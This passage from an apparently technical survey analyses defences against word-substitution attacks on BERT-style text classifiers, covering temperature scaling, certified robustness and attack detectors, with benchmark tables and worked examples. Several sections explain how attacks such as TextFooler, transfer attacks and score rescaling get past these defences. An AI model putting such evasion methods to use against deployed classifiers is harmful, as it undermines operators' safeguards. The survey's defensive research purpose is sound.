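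The other defences regularise the classifier, mostly by reducing its confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label from 100% to, say, 90% and divides the rest among the other labels. Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a set level instead of letting it fall towards zero.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training at a high temperature. A classifier produces a raw score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. With two labels whose scores differ by g, its confidence at temperature T is

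1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10. To reach 88% at T = 10, the network has to widen the gap to 20. The wider gap is meant to make the label harder to flip.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin tested seven existing defences and their own, TTSO++, on six datasets. Two contain short film reviews, one is for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, another is for judging whether one sentence implies the other, and two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On the first four, they attacked BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the newer BGE-M3 with TextFooler and TextBugger. On the multiple-choice questions, they attacked only RoBERTa, and only with TextFooler.

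These results are for RoBERTa on SST-2, one of the film-review datasets. Wang and Lin call Raina and colleagues' method TTSO, and ran it at T = 10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1× |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6× |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2× |
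| Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.2× |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1× |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 1.2× |
| TTSO | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1× |
| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1× |

TTSO++ had the highest accuracy under both attacks for all four models on the first four datasets. Its clean accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the undefended model's. On the two multiple-choice datasets, it had almost no lead. On one of them, it scored 63.0% under attack, compared with 62.3% for TAVAT and 58.0% with no defence.

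TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each text according to the classifier's uncertainty:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Wang and Lin credit this adjustment for the improvement over TTSO. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so T varies only between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

The large lead of both temperature methods may also be partly an artefact of how the attacks search. After training at T = 10, the classifier runs at T = 1, where a score gap of 20 means 99.9999998% confidence. Even if deleting a word halves that gap, confidence falls by less than 0.005 percentage points. The word importance scores that guide a greedy attack therefore shrink to almost nothing.

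Raina and colleagues created what they call an illusion of robustness by lowering the temperature of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier after training it on MR. This raises the classifier's confidence without changing any label. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, but fell back to 17.8% when the attacker rescaled the scores to a normal range before searching.

Training at a high temperature still improves accuracy under attack when the scores are rescaled, but by less. With rescaled scores, Raina and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Wang and Lin, also using MR and a version of DeBERTa, report a rise from 9.9% to 47.8% under TextFooler, but they ran the attacks at default settings, which do not rescale the scores. Although the two studies used different training temperatures, so their figures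 are not directly comparable, the benchmark probably overstates the lead of temperature scaling.

Rescaling requires access to the classifier's raw scores. An attacker without that access can make adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier and try them on the protected one. Raina and colleagues found that this also lowered accuracy, though by less than rescaling did.

### Carrying bounds through the network

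Even if an attack fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate for a text x is a proof that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x), so no attack limited to S(x) can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each part of the network could take under any allowed substitution. Suppose a text contains only the word "good", which the attacker may replace with "great" or "fine", and each word vector has two coordinates, a and b. The numbers below are invented.

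| Word | a | b | Score, 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

1. The method records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. Here a lies in [0.4, 0.9] and b in [0.1, 0.3].
2. It calculates the lowest and highest score these ranges allow. The lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.
3. If a score above 0 means "positive", the whole range is positive and the text is certified.

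The ranges from each layer become the inputs to the next, so one pass through the network covers every combination of substitutions without listing them.

The ranges can be too wide. The lowest real score in the example is 0.7, but the calculated minimum is 0.5 because the calculation combines the a of "fine" with the b of "good". If the cut-off for "positive" were 0.6, the certificate would fail even though no substitution could change the label. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use with BERT.

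Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training the network to reduce the upper bound on its loss. On IMDB, they certified 74.2% of reviews with a convolutional network, a smaller and older design than BERT. Accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of reviews were robust but uncertified. Clean accuracy fell from 89% with normal training to 81%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in normal training, but certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

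### Turning a vote into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many random variants of a text and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no allowed alteration to the text can change it.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a list of up to 100 related words. It classifies many variants of the text, each made by replacing every word with a random entry from its list, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes "perfect" to "spotless", SAFER draws from the list for "spotless". The two words' lists overlap, so many variants could have come from either text, which limits how much the attacker's change can shift the vote.

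For word i, let oᵢ be the smallest share of its sampling list that it has in common with the list of any allowed synonym. Ye and colleagues proved that if the attacker may replace every word, the vote share of any label can change by at most

D = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N

Let p_A be the share of the correct label and p_B that of the runner-up. At worst, the correct label loses D and the runner-up gains D, so the text is certified if

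p_A − p_B − 2D > 0

Take "Perfect performance by the actor", and suppose that only "perfect" and "performance" have synonyms. The overlaps and votes are invented.

1. The overlaps are 0.95 and 0.90, so D = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145.
2. SAFER classifies 5,000 variants. It labels 4,000 positive and 1,000 negative, so the shares are 0.80 and 0.20.
3. In the worst case, the shares become 0.655 and 0.345. The remaining margin is 0.60 − 0.29 = 0.31.
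4. The shares are estimates from a sample, so SAFER subtracts a further 0.046 to be 99% confident. The result, 0.264, is above zero, and the text is certified.

If only 3,100 variants were positive, the margin would be 0.24 − 0.29 = −0.05, so SAFER could not certify the text, even though there might be no successful attack on it.

Long texts are harder to certify because the overlaps multiply. Twenty replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.95, would give D = 0.64, and even a unanimous vote could not certify the prediction. SAFER partly avoids this because all the words in a small cluster of synonyms have identical sampling lists, so their overlap is exactly 1.

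SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. Without the defence, BERT's accuracy was 91% on clean text and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

Longer sampling lists make the vote more stable but change the text more. With a convolutional network on IMDB, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

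Most of the computation happens when the classifier is in use. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 classifier runs to certify one text, so certifying 10,000 comments would take 50 million runs. DNE uses only 16 runs per text but provides no certificate.

### Beyond synonym lists

SAFER's certificate assumes that the attacker uses a known synonym table. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption with a method called RanMASK. RanMASK hides a random selection of words in each variant of the text and assumes only a limit on how many words the attacker changes. A misspelling counts as one changed word, just as a synonym does.

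Suppose a text has n words, the attacker changes d of them, and each variant leaves s words visible. The chance that a variant shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If all the changed words are hidden, the variant is the same as one made from the original text, so Δ limits how far the vote can move. With 20 words, 2 of them visible and 1 changed, Δ is 0.1. With 10 visible, it rises to 0.5, and even a unanimous vote between two labels would earn no certificate under this simple bound.

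Strong guarantees therefore require hiding most of the text. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK on AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic. When RanMASK hid 40% of the words, it had 96.2% accuracy and could certify at least half of the articles against one changed word. When it hid 90%, accuracy fell to 91.1%, but it could certify at least half of the articles against five changed words. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues could certify half of the reviews against only two changed words, probably because a few visible words are often enough to identify a topic but not an opinion.

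A guarantee that the predicted label will stay the same when any two words change can also be undesirable, because it would cover changing "perfect performance" to "terrible performance", where the label ought to change.

Masking keeps every word in its place, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes each token independently with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.9 and an attacker inserts one token. The inserted token is deleted in 90% of variants, which could equally have come from the original text, so the insertion can change any label's share of the vote by at most 0.1. The guarantee covers a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses an adaptable deletion rate. *Text-CRS* (2023) also covers reordering, by randomly permuting the words' positions as well as changing their vectors.

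### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds against every attack whose result stays inside the perturbation set, whatever search algorithm the attacker uses and even if the attacker has the classifier's parameters. Adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how the defence works, therefore have no advantage inside the set. Certification is not agnostic to the type of alteration, however, because the proof covers only alterations specified in advance.

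SAFER's certificate for a review covers replacing "perfect" with "spotless" if the synonym table lists that pair, but it doesn't cover the misspelling "perfcet" or a paraphrase. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as replacing words. This does not contradict RanMASK's certificates, since rewriting a phrase can easily change more words than they cover.

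A certificate also does not show that a label is correct. An operator usually sees only the text that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the synonym table allows each substitution in both directions, a certificate for that text proves that the classifier would have given the original the same label, but that label could be wrong for both.

### Larger language models

Running a model thousands of times per text takes much more computation with a large language model than with BERT. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by first using a language model to pick out the most important words. It then masks some of these words at random, fills the gaps with synonyms and groups the resulting variants by meaning. It counts votes only from the variants in the largest group.

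CluCERT's certificate covers changes to the words the language model selects, not changes to the raw text. An attacker who edits the raw text might cause the model to select different words, which the certificate would not cover.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies language models against changes in a prompt's format and wording, but allows a set share of the variants to fail. If that share is 10%, a certified prompt should still work for at least 90% of its variants. The method could certify unmodified models only to a limited extent, but reducing their biases towards particular answers helped. The guarantee is useful against accidental variation but offers much less protection from an attacker, who can search for the variants that fail.

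Certifying a language model is harder than certifying a classifier, which returns a single label. A language model writes token by token, so changing one token alters the probabilities of all those that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also points out that standard certificates count any change of token as a failure, even when the new wording is harmless. It instead certifies that an attacker who tampers with training data cannot induce particular harmful outputs. For altered inputs, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes certifying the whole process of generating text and following instructions as challenging.

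## Detectors that delete words and measure the classifier's reaction

These detectors test only one kind of edit, deleting a word, and treat a large change in the classifier's output as a sign of attack. Certification, by contrast, requires showing that no allowed edit would change the text's label.

Removing a word tends to change the prediction more in an adversarial text than in a clean one. The attacker may have planted that word, in which case removing it can also remove the wrong label. The text may also lie close to the decision boundary, because most attacks stop at the first label flip. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and a word adds 0.5 to the predicted label's lead in raw score. If the classifier is 99% confident, removing the word lowers its confidence to 98.4%. If it is 55% confident, removing the word lowers its confidence to 43%, which flips the label.

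### Learning from sorted reactions

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured this effect with a quantity they call word-level differential reaction, or WDR. Let y* be the label of the full text x, and let f(x∖xᵢ)_y be the raw score of label y after a marker for "unknown word" has taken the place of word xᵢ. Then

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖xᵢ)_y

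A negative value means that deleting the word flips the label. In an example from Mosca and colleagues, an attack on a negative film review changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the classifier then labelled the review positive.

| Word removed | WDR, original review | WDR, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
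| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

This example shows both reasons. Removing either planted word restores the correct label. But removing "absolutely", which the attacker never touched, also reduces the gap by 3.23 in the altered review, compared with 0.03 in the original.

To build a detector, Mosca and colleagues generated one adversarial example for each clean text, computed the WDR of every word, sorted each text's values into a list, and padded the list with zeros to a fixed length. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to distinguish the lists from clean and adversarial texts. Five other types of model did almost as well. An analysis of the trained detector showed that it relied mostly on the first three values in the list, which fits with attacks often needing to change only two or three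 words.

The detector therefore needs adversarial training data, and how general it is depends on how well it works beyond that data. The table gives F1 scores for a detector trained only on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB reviews. FGWS is the detector that replaces rare words with common synonyms.

| Test data | Attack | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS (as in training) | 0.921 | 0.895 |
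| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.942 | 0.860 |
| IMDB | Genetic search | 0.885 | 0.838 |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.880 | 0.656 |
| AG News | BAE | 0.810 | 0.558 |
| MR | PWWS | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| MR | BAE | 0.685 | 0.294 |

WDR lost little performance on long reviews when the attack changed, and it did better on TextFooler than on the attack it was trained on. BAE, whose replacements are often common words, hurt WDR far less than it hurt FGWS. WDR also transferred from DistilBERT to BERT without loss, though its F1 fell to 0.84 on two older types of network.

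Short reviews hurt the detector's performance more than new attacks did. On MR, it still caught 82% of BAE's adversarial texts, but its F1 implies that it also flagged more than 40% of clean ones. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only a few words that matter, which makes it hard to distinguish an ordinary keyword from one inserted by an attack.

Tuck and Verma, citing WDR, write that detectors based on the classifier's output often overfit to particular attacks. They did not run WDR, and the table suggests that their criticism is too strong for word replacement, which all four attacks here use. It may be fair for other alterations. Mosca and colleagues expected WDR to work to some extent on misspellings but did not test it on them.

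### Dividing the credit between words

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that duplicate each other. Suppose a review contains "dull" and "tedious", and the classifier's confidence in "negative" is 0.95 with both words, 0.90 with either alone and 0.50 with neither. Deleting either word lowers confidence by only 0.05, but deleting both lowers it by 0.45.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide credit for the output among the words. The Shapley value of word i is a weighted average, over every set S of the other words, of f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), the change in output when i is added to S. Adding "dull" raises the output by 0.40 when the set is empty and by 0.05 when it contains "tedious", so its value is 0.225. "Tedious" has the same value, and the two add up to 0.45. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice software approximates the values.

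In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn, Mosca and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on SHAP values. They cut or padded each text to 100 words, computed a value for every word and label, and trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network to separate clean texts from PWWS attacks on an LSTM. The best F1 scores were 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2. A few thousand texts were enough to train the detectors.

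Transfer was much worse than for WDR. Huber and colleagues tried moving the neural-network detector from one set of reviews to another:

| Trained on | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. One likely cause is that this detector receives one input per word position, so it can learn patterns specific to a dataset, such as where reviewers put their verdict. WDR, by contrast, sorts its inputs, which discards position. Huber and colleagues tested only PWWS, so their results don't show how well the detector handles attacks absent from training. They also doubted that the method would extend to negations or paraphrased sentences.

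### TextDefense, step by step

Shen and colleagues dispensed with the trained detector. TextDefense reduces the classifier's reactions to one number and compares it with a threshold:

1. It classifies the whole text x and records the predicted label y and the confidence F_y(x).
2. It deletes each word wᵢ in turn and classifies what remains. The word importance score is sᵢ = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1.
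3. It computes H = −Σ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|, which the researchers call the entropy of the scores. The absolute values are there because some words count against the predicted label.
4. It flags the text if H exceeds the threshold.

The detector's first two steps match the start of a TextFooler attack. Shen and colleagues reasoned that an attack removes the words that best support the correct label, leaving the classifier to rely on many words that should be irrelevant. They found that in clean texts, either no single word mattered, because several supported the label, or a few relevant words mattered and the rest scored close to zero. In adversarial texts, many words had high scores.

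The formula as printed adds up the terms for all words, but the published numbers make sense only if H is an average per word. With natural logarithms, one word with a score of 0.5 adds 0.35 to the sum, yet the thresholds lie between 0.04 and 0.07 and the paper's histogram of H runs from 0 to 0.25. Shen and colleagues also report that a random sample of words gives nearly the same H as the full text, which would be true of an average but not of a sum. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention dividing by the number of words.

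The scores below are invented, for two texts of 20 words each.

| Word importance scores | Sum | Average per word | At a threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: one word at 0.5, nineteen at 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.024 | Passes |
| Adversarial: five at 0.3, five at 0.1, ten at 0.01 | 3.42 | 0.171 | Flagged |

Under the unaveraged formula, both texts would be far above the threshold.

### Scale as well as spread

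Entropy in the usual sense applies to probabilities that add up to 1 and measures only how evenly they are spread. Word importance scores have no fixed total, so H also depends on their size. If all 20 words score 0.001, H averages 0.007 per word. If all 20 score 0.1, it averages 0.23. Rescaling both lists to add up to 1 would make them identical, with the same entropy. The size of the scores separates a robust text, where no word matters much, from a fragile one, where every word does.

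A word's contribution rises with the size of its score, |s|, to a peak of 0.37 when |s| is also about 0.37, then falls to zero when |s| is 1. A word with a score of 0.9 adds 0.09, less than the 0.15 from a word with a score of 0.05. TextDefense is therefore more likely to flag a text with many moderately important words than one with a single decisive word, in keeping with the patterns the researchers saw.

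But the tolerance depends on length. The illustrative scores in the opening example, "Perfect performance by the actor", were 0.39, 0.05 and 0.02. If the other two words score zero, H averages 0.12, so TextDefense would flag a clean, correctly classified review. In a text of 88 words, the average length in the Amazon data, the same three scores would add less than 0.01 to H.

Entropy does not seem essential. Shen and colleagues compared nine ways of summarising the scores, and the gap between the upper and lower quartiles had an average AUC of 0.972, close to entropy's 0.975. The plain mean had an average AUC of only about 0.70, probably in part because positive and negative scores cancel out.

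They also tried replacing deletion with gradients, which need far fewer runs of the classifier. The AUC fell to between 0.12 and 0.26, and the researchers concluded that gradients don't capture a word's real importance. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups fairly well in the wrong direction. The formula may be the cause, because a gradient can exceed 1, which makes −|s| log |s| negative. Other detectors use gradients successfully. *TextShield* starts from the argument that a gradient-based attack changes the most salient words most, and it trains a detector on saliency instead of applying a fixed formula.

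### Results on standard attacks

These are TextDefense's AUCs in the tests where FGWS, DISP and the translation-based TextShield served as baselines. The victim classifier is BERT.

| Dataset | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.968 | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| Yelp | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| Twitter | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.835 |

TextShield did slightly better than TextDefense against TextBugger on Amazon and Yelp. But against PWWS, which was absent from TextShield's training data, TextDefense's AUC was higher by 0.11 on Amazon and 0.06 on Yelp. TextDefense's AUC on these two datasets also hardly varied between attacks with and without typos, which matters more for a claim that it works across attacks.

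TextDefense did worse on Twitter, where it caught 68% of PWWS examples and flagged 14% of clean tweets at a threshold of 0.07. As with the other detectors, this is probably partly because some altered tweets were no longer abusive. The tweets are also short, at about 16 words each, so a few genuine keywords can raise the average considerably.

In tests on five further attacks, TextDefense's AUC was 0.99 for an older synonym attack, 0.97 for a genetic attack, 0.96 for DeepWordBug's typos, 0.93 for BAE and 0.85 for BERT-Attack. BAE and BERT-Attack are the two that take their replacements from a language model, and they also produced the most fluent texts. An automatic checker rated 82% of BERT-Attack's output and 70% of BAE's as acceptable English, compared with 30% to 59% for the other three. TextDefense never examines fluency directly, but some of its success may depend on clumsy substitutes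 that the classifier cannot interpret. Its lower AUC against BERT-Attack is a real weakness in a defence meant to work on every attack, since BERT-Attack succeeded on 98% of its attempts.

All these attacks stop soon after the label flips. When Shen and colleagues made three of them continue until confidence in the correct label fell below 2%, the average AUC dropped to 0.64.

### Other classifiers and transferred attacks

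On Amazon reviews, TextDefense worked at least as well with other BERT-like networks as with BERT itself. Its AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART. With an LSTM that performed poorly on IMDB, its average AUC was only 0.81.

The detector also worked when classifiers were trained on one of the Amazon, Yelp and IMDB datasets and tested on another, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98.

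In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute classifier, attacks it, and submits the resulting texts to the real one. When both classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews, with no texts in common, TextDefense's AUC was 0.91 to 0.94. When the attacker trained the substitute on Yelp reviews, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.86. Shen and colleagues connect such differences to how well each classifier generalises. Another likely reason is that the attack stops at the substitute's decision boundary, so the text may be some distance past the real classifier's boundary and less fragile.

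The researchers used the same approach on three online sentiment services, because calling them repeatedly during an attack was too slow. Between 13% and 38% of the transferred texts fooled a service. TextDefense then detected them with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 on Symanto, 0.88 to 0.91 on NLPTown and 0.88 to 0.95 on CardiffNLP. It needs only the confidence that a service returns, so a customer could run it without the provider's help. The researchers excluded services that processed the model's confidence before returning it.

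### How many words are enough

Checking every word of an average Amazon review takes 89 queries. Shen and colleagues tried deleting only a random sample of the words. Sampling two words takes three queries and gave an AUC of 0.944 on Amazon, compared with 0.965 for ten words and 0.975 for all of them.

Testing just two random words is nearly enough, which helps explain why the method works. In these researchers' tests, TextFooler changed about 10% of the words in a text, so two words drawn at random would include a changed one only about 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If the classifier reacted strongly only when changed words were deleted, a sample of two would usually miss them and the AUC would be much lower. The classifier must therefore be sensitive to deletions across most of the text.

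Tuck and Verma found a similar effect in the classifier's internal representations. Masking the words that gradients ranked as most important moved the representations of adversarial texts 1.93 times as far as those of clean texts, and masking random words moved them 1.88 times as far. The closeness of these ratios means that detection needs little compute, but also that the signal comes largely from how near a text is to the decision boundary, which the attacker can change.

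### Better classifiers are easier to guard

Shen and colleagues expected detection to depend on how well the victim classifier generalises, meaning how accurate it is on texts it has not seen. They trained seven classifiers per dataset on between 500 and 500,000 reviews. These are the results for the smallest and largest training sets on Yelp, averaged over three attacks:

| Training reviews | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | TextDefense AUC |
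|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.2% | 83.3% | 0.938 |
| 500,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 0.973 |

With more training data, the classifier became more accurate and easier to attack, but the attacks became easier to detect. A second experiment used a Yelp classifier saved at 20 points during training. TextDefense's AUC and the classifier's accuracy both rose steeply over the first five points, then levelled off.

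The researchers conjecture that a well-trained classifier has a more complex decision boundary, so more texts lie close to it, but they did not measure complexity. A simpler possible explanation is that a more accurate classifier is probably more confident on clean texts, so deleting a word changes its output less and clean texts are easier to distinguish from adversarial ones. Under either explanation, detection should be worse with a poorly trained classifier than the main results suggest.

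### The claim to be first

Shen and colleagues describe TextDefense as, to their knowledge, the first text defence that is agnostic to the type of attack. They cite neither WDR nor *TREATED*, in which Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) had already described their detector as a universal defence that makes no assumptions about the attack.

TREATED does not delete words. It splits the classifier's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, into several parts. Each part feeds the same later layers, so each forms a slightly different "reference model", and the models train together. They should agree on clean texts and disagree on adversarial ones. Let p be the probability that they agree on a clean text and q the probability that they agree on an adversarial one. If half of all texts are adversarial, the chance that a text is adversarial given disagreement is

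(1 − q) / (2 − p − q)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.1, this is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 95%.

With a convolutional network on IMDB, TREATED caught 96% of examples from each of TextFooler, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, with false positive rates of 5% to 6%. It did worse with RoBERTa, catching 69% of PWWS examples, 59% of DeepWordBug's and 50% of TextBugger's, with false positive rates between 13% and 16%. The reference models agreed on only 8% of PWWS examples in the convolutional network tests, compared with 50% in the RoBERTa tests.

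TREATED is therefore a weaker detector than TextDefense on modern classifiers, but it came first and is at least as agnostic. It trains on no adversarial examples, assumes no type of alteration, and looks for disagreement instead of comparing a score with a tuned threshold. WDR challenges the claim less directly, because it trains on adversarial examples and targets word replacement, but it used the central idea of deleting words to expose an attack before TextDefense did. *Con-Detect* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2023), published in the same year as TextDefense, describes a similar detector. It also needs no adversarial training data, and it flags texts in which the words' cumulative contribution to the output is unusually high.

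The defender tunes TextDefense's threshold on locally generated adversarial examples, which is an exception to the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge. Shen and colleagues repeated the tuning with seven attacks, including typos and BAE, and the best value was always between 0.04 and 0.06. The choice of attack therefore matters little, at least among attacks that stop near the classifier's decision boundary. Using 50 or 500 examples also made little difference.

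The choice of clean texts may matter more. At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate was 9% on the original texts from one synonym attack and 19% on those from BAE. BAE succeeds on fewer texts, so the classifier's predictions on those texts were probably fragile before the attack. The researchers also recommend a threshold of 0.07 for Twitter and for Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, but even then TextDefense flagged 22% of clean Jigsaw comments on average. An operator could set the threshold without adversarial examples by choosing the value that flags a fixed share of clean texts, say 10%, but would have to choose it again for each classifier and each kind of text.

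## Detectors that replace or mask words

TextDefense and WDR measure how much the classifier's output changes when words are deleted. The detectors in this section instead try to undo the attack by replacing or masking some of the words, then check whether the predicted label changes. They don't have to recover the original text, because undoing part of an attack is often enough to restore the original label.

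### Why undoing part of an attack can be enough

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport". The PWWS attack replaced "test" with "tryout" and "wireless" with "radiocommunication", which changed a convolutional network's label from science and technology to business. The label stayed correct when only "test" was replaced with "tryout", or when "wireless" was also replaced with a different synonym, such as "radio".

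Undoing a single substitution can restore the correct label because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips. Suppose the correct label leads by 2.0 in raw score and each substitution cuts the lead by 0.8 (the numbers are invented). Two substitutions leave a lead of 0.4. A third takes it to −0.4, and the attack stops. Undoing any one of the three brings the lead back to 0.4 and restores the correct label. If the attacker continued to six substitutions, the lead would be −2.8 and the defender would have to undo four.

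In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) hypothesize that an attack's substitutions influence one another and jointly mislead the classifier, so randomly changing words can disrupt their combined effect. To test this, they attacked a convolutional network with TextFooler on 1,000 AG News articles and then masked random words. With 40% of the words masked, accuracy on clean texts stayed above 90%, and about half of the adversarial texts regained their correct label.

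The test supports the practical conclusion better than it supports the explanation. In the example with invented scores, undoing one substitution works even though the substitutions don't interact. Undoing a single substitution also can't always be enough. If an attack changed three words, masking 40% of the text would hide at least one of them 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), yet only about half of the texts recovered. Some recoveries may also have little to do with the changed words, since Shen and colleagues found that the classifier's output on adversarial texts shifts even when the deleted words are ones the attacker probably never touched.

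### Random synonyms and a vote

Masking many words destroys meaning, so Wang and colleagues tried replacing random words with synonyms. This recovered more of the adversarial texts and did less damage to clean ones. Their detector, RS&V (Randomized Substitution and Vote), works as follows:

1. It collects synonyms for each word from WordNet, plus up to six neighbours from a table of word vectors. It leaves the most frequent words, such as "the", alone.
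2. It replaces a random 60% of the words with random synonyms, or 80% on the longer IMDB reviews.
3. It repeats this until it has 25 variants, adds up the classifier's raw scores across them, and takes the label with the highest total.
4. If that label differs from the one for the incoming text, RS&V flags the text and offers the voted label as a correction.

RS&V's variants can be poor English. In one example, a convolutional network classified an article about a flaw in tabbed browsing as science and technology with 99.0% confidence. After a TextFooler attack, it chose world news with 54.2% confidence. One of RS&V's variants begins "Tabbed seek mistakes" and describes "a security flaw that blue users at risk". The vote across the variants still returned science and technology, with 93.6% confidence.

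The table gives F1 scores with a BERT classifier, averaged over five synonym attacks. Yahoo! Answers is a dataset for sorting questions into ten topics.

| Dataset | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.789 | 0.871 | 0.921 |
| IMDB | 0.796 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.930 |

On IMDB, the attacks cut BERT's accuracy to an average of 14.6%, and RS&V's voted labels raised it to 88.7%. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.1% with the detector and 91.9% without it.

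RS&V needs no training and has no threshold, but Wang and colleagues used adversarial examples to study its settings. Against TextFooler, detection improved until the substitution rate reached 60%, which became the default. Results were worst with a single variant and stable with ten or more.

RS&V is designed for attacks that replace words with synonyms, and Wang and colleagues tested it on no other kind. Like FGWS, it would leave a misspelling such as "sm4rt" in place, so it could detect the attack only if replacing the surrounding words changed the predicted label. Wang and colleagues report that RS&V lost little accuracy when attackers could run the detector during their search, and suggest that its randomness misled the attackers.

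### Masking a word and refilling it

A masked language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses one in a detector called MLMD. MLMD is based on the conjecture that normal texts occupy a small region, or manifold, within the space of all possible texts, and that attacks push a text out of it. Masking a word and refilling it with the model should move an adversarial text back towards the region but leave a normal text roughly where it was.

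MLMD masks each word in turn and takes the model's three best guesses for the gap. A text of n words therefore gives 3n variants, each of which differs from the incoming text in at most one word. The score is the share of variants that keep the original label:

S = (variants with the same label as the incoming text) / 3n

For a 40-word article, MLMD builds 120 variants. If 90 of them keep the label, S is 0.75. A low score indicates an attack.

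Suppose an attacker changed three of the 40 words. Only nine variants replace one of those three, so if the other 111 kept the wrong label, S would be at least 111/120, or 0.925. MLMD could then separate adversarial texts from clean ones only if clean texts scored very close to 1, which Zhang and colleagues found they did. Detection is also easier if refilling words the attacker left unchanged flips an adversarial text's label.

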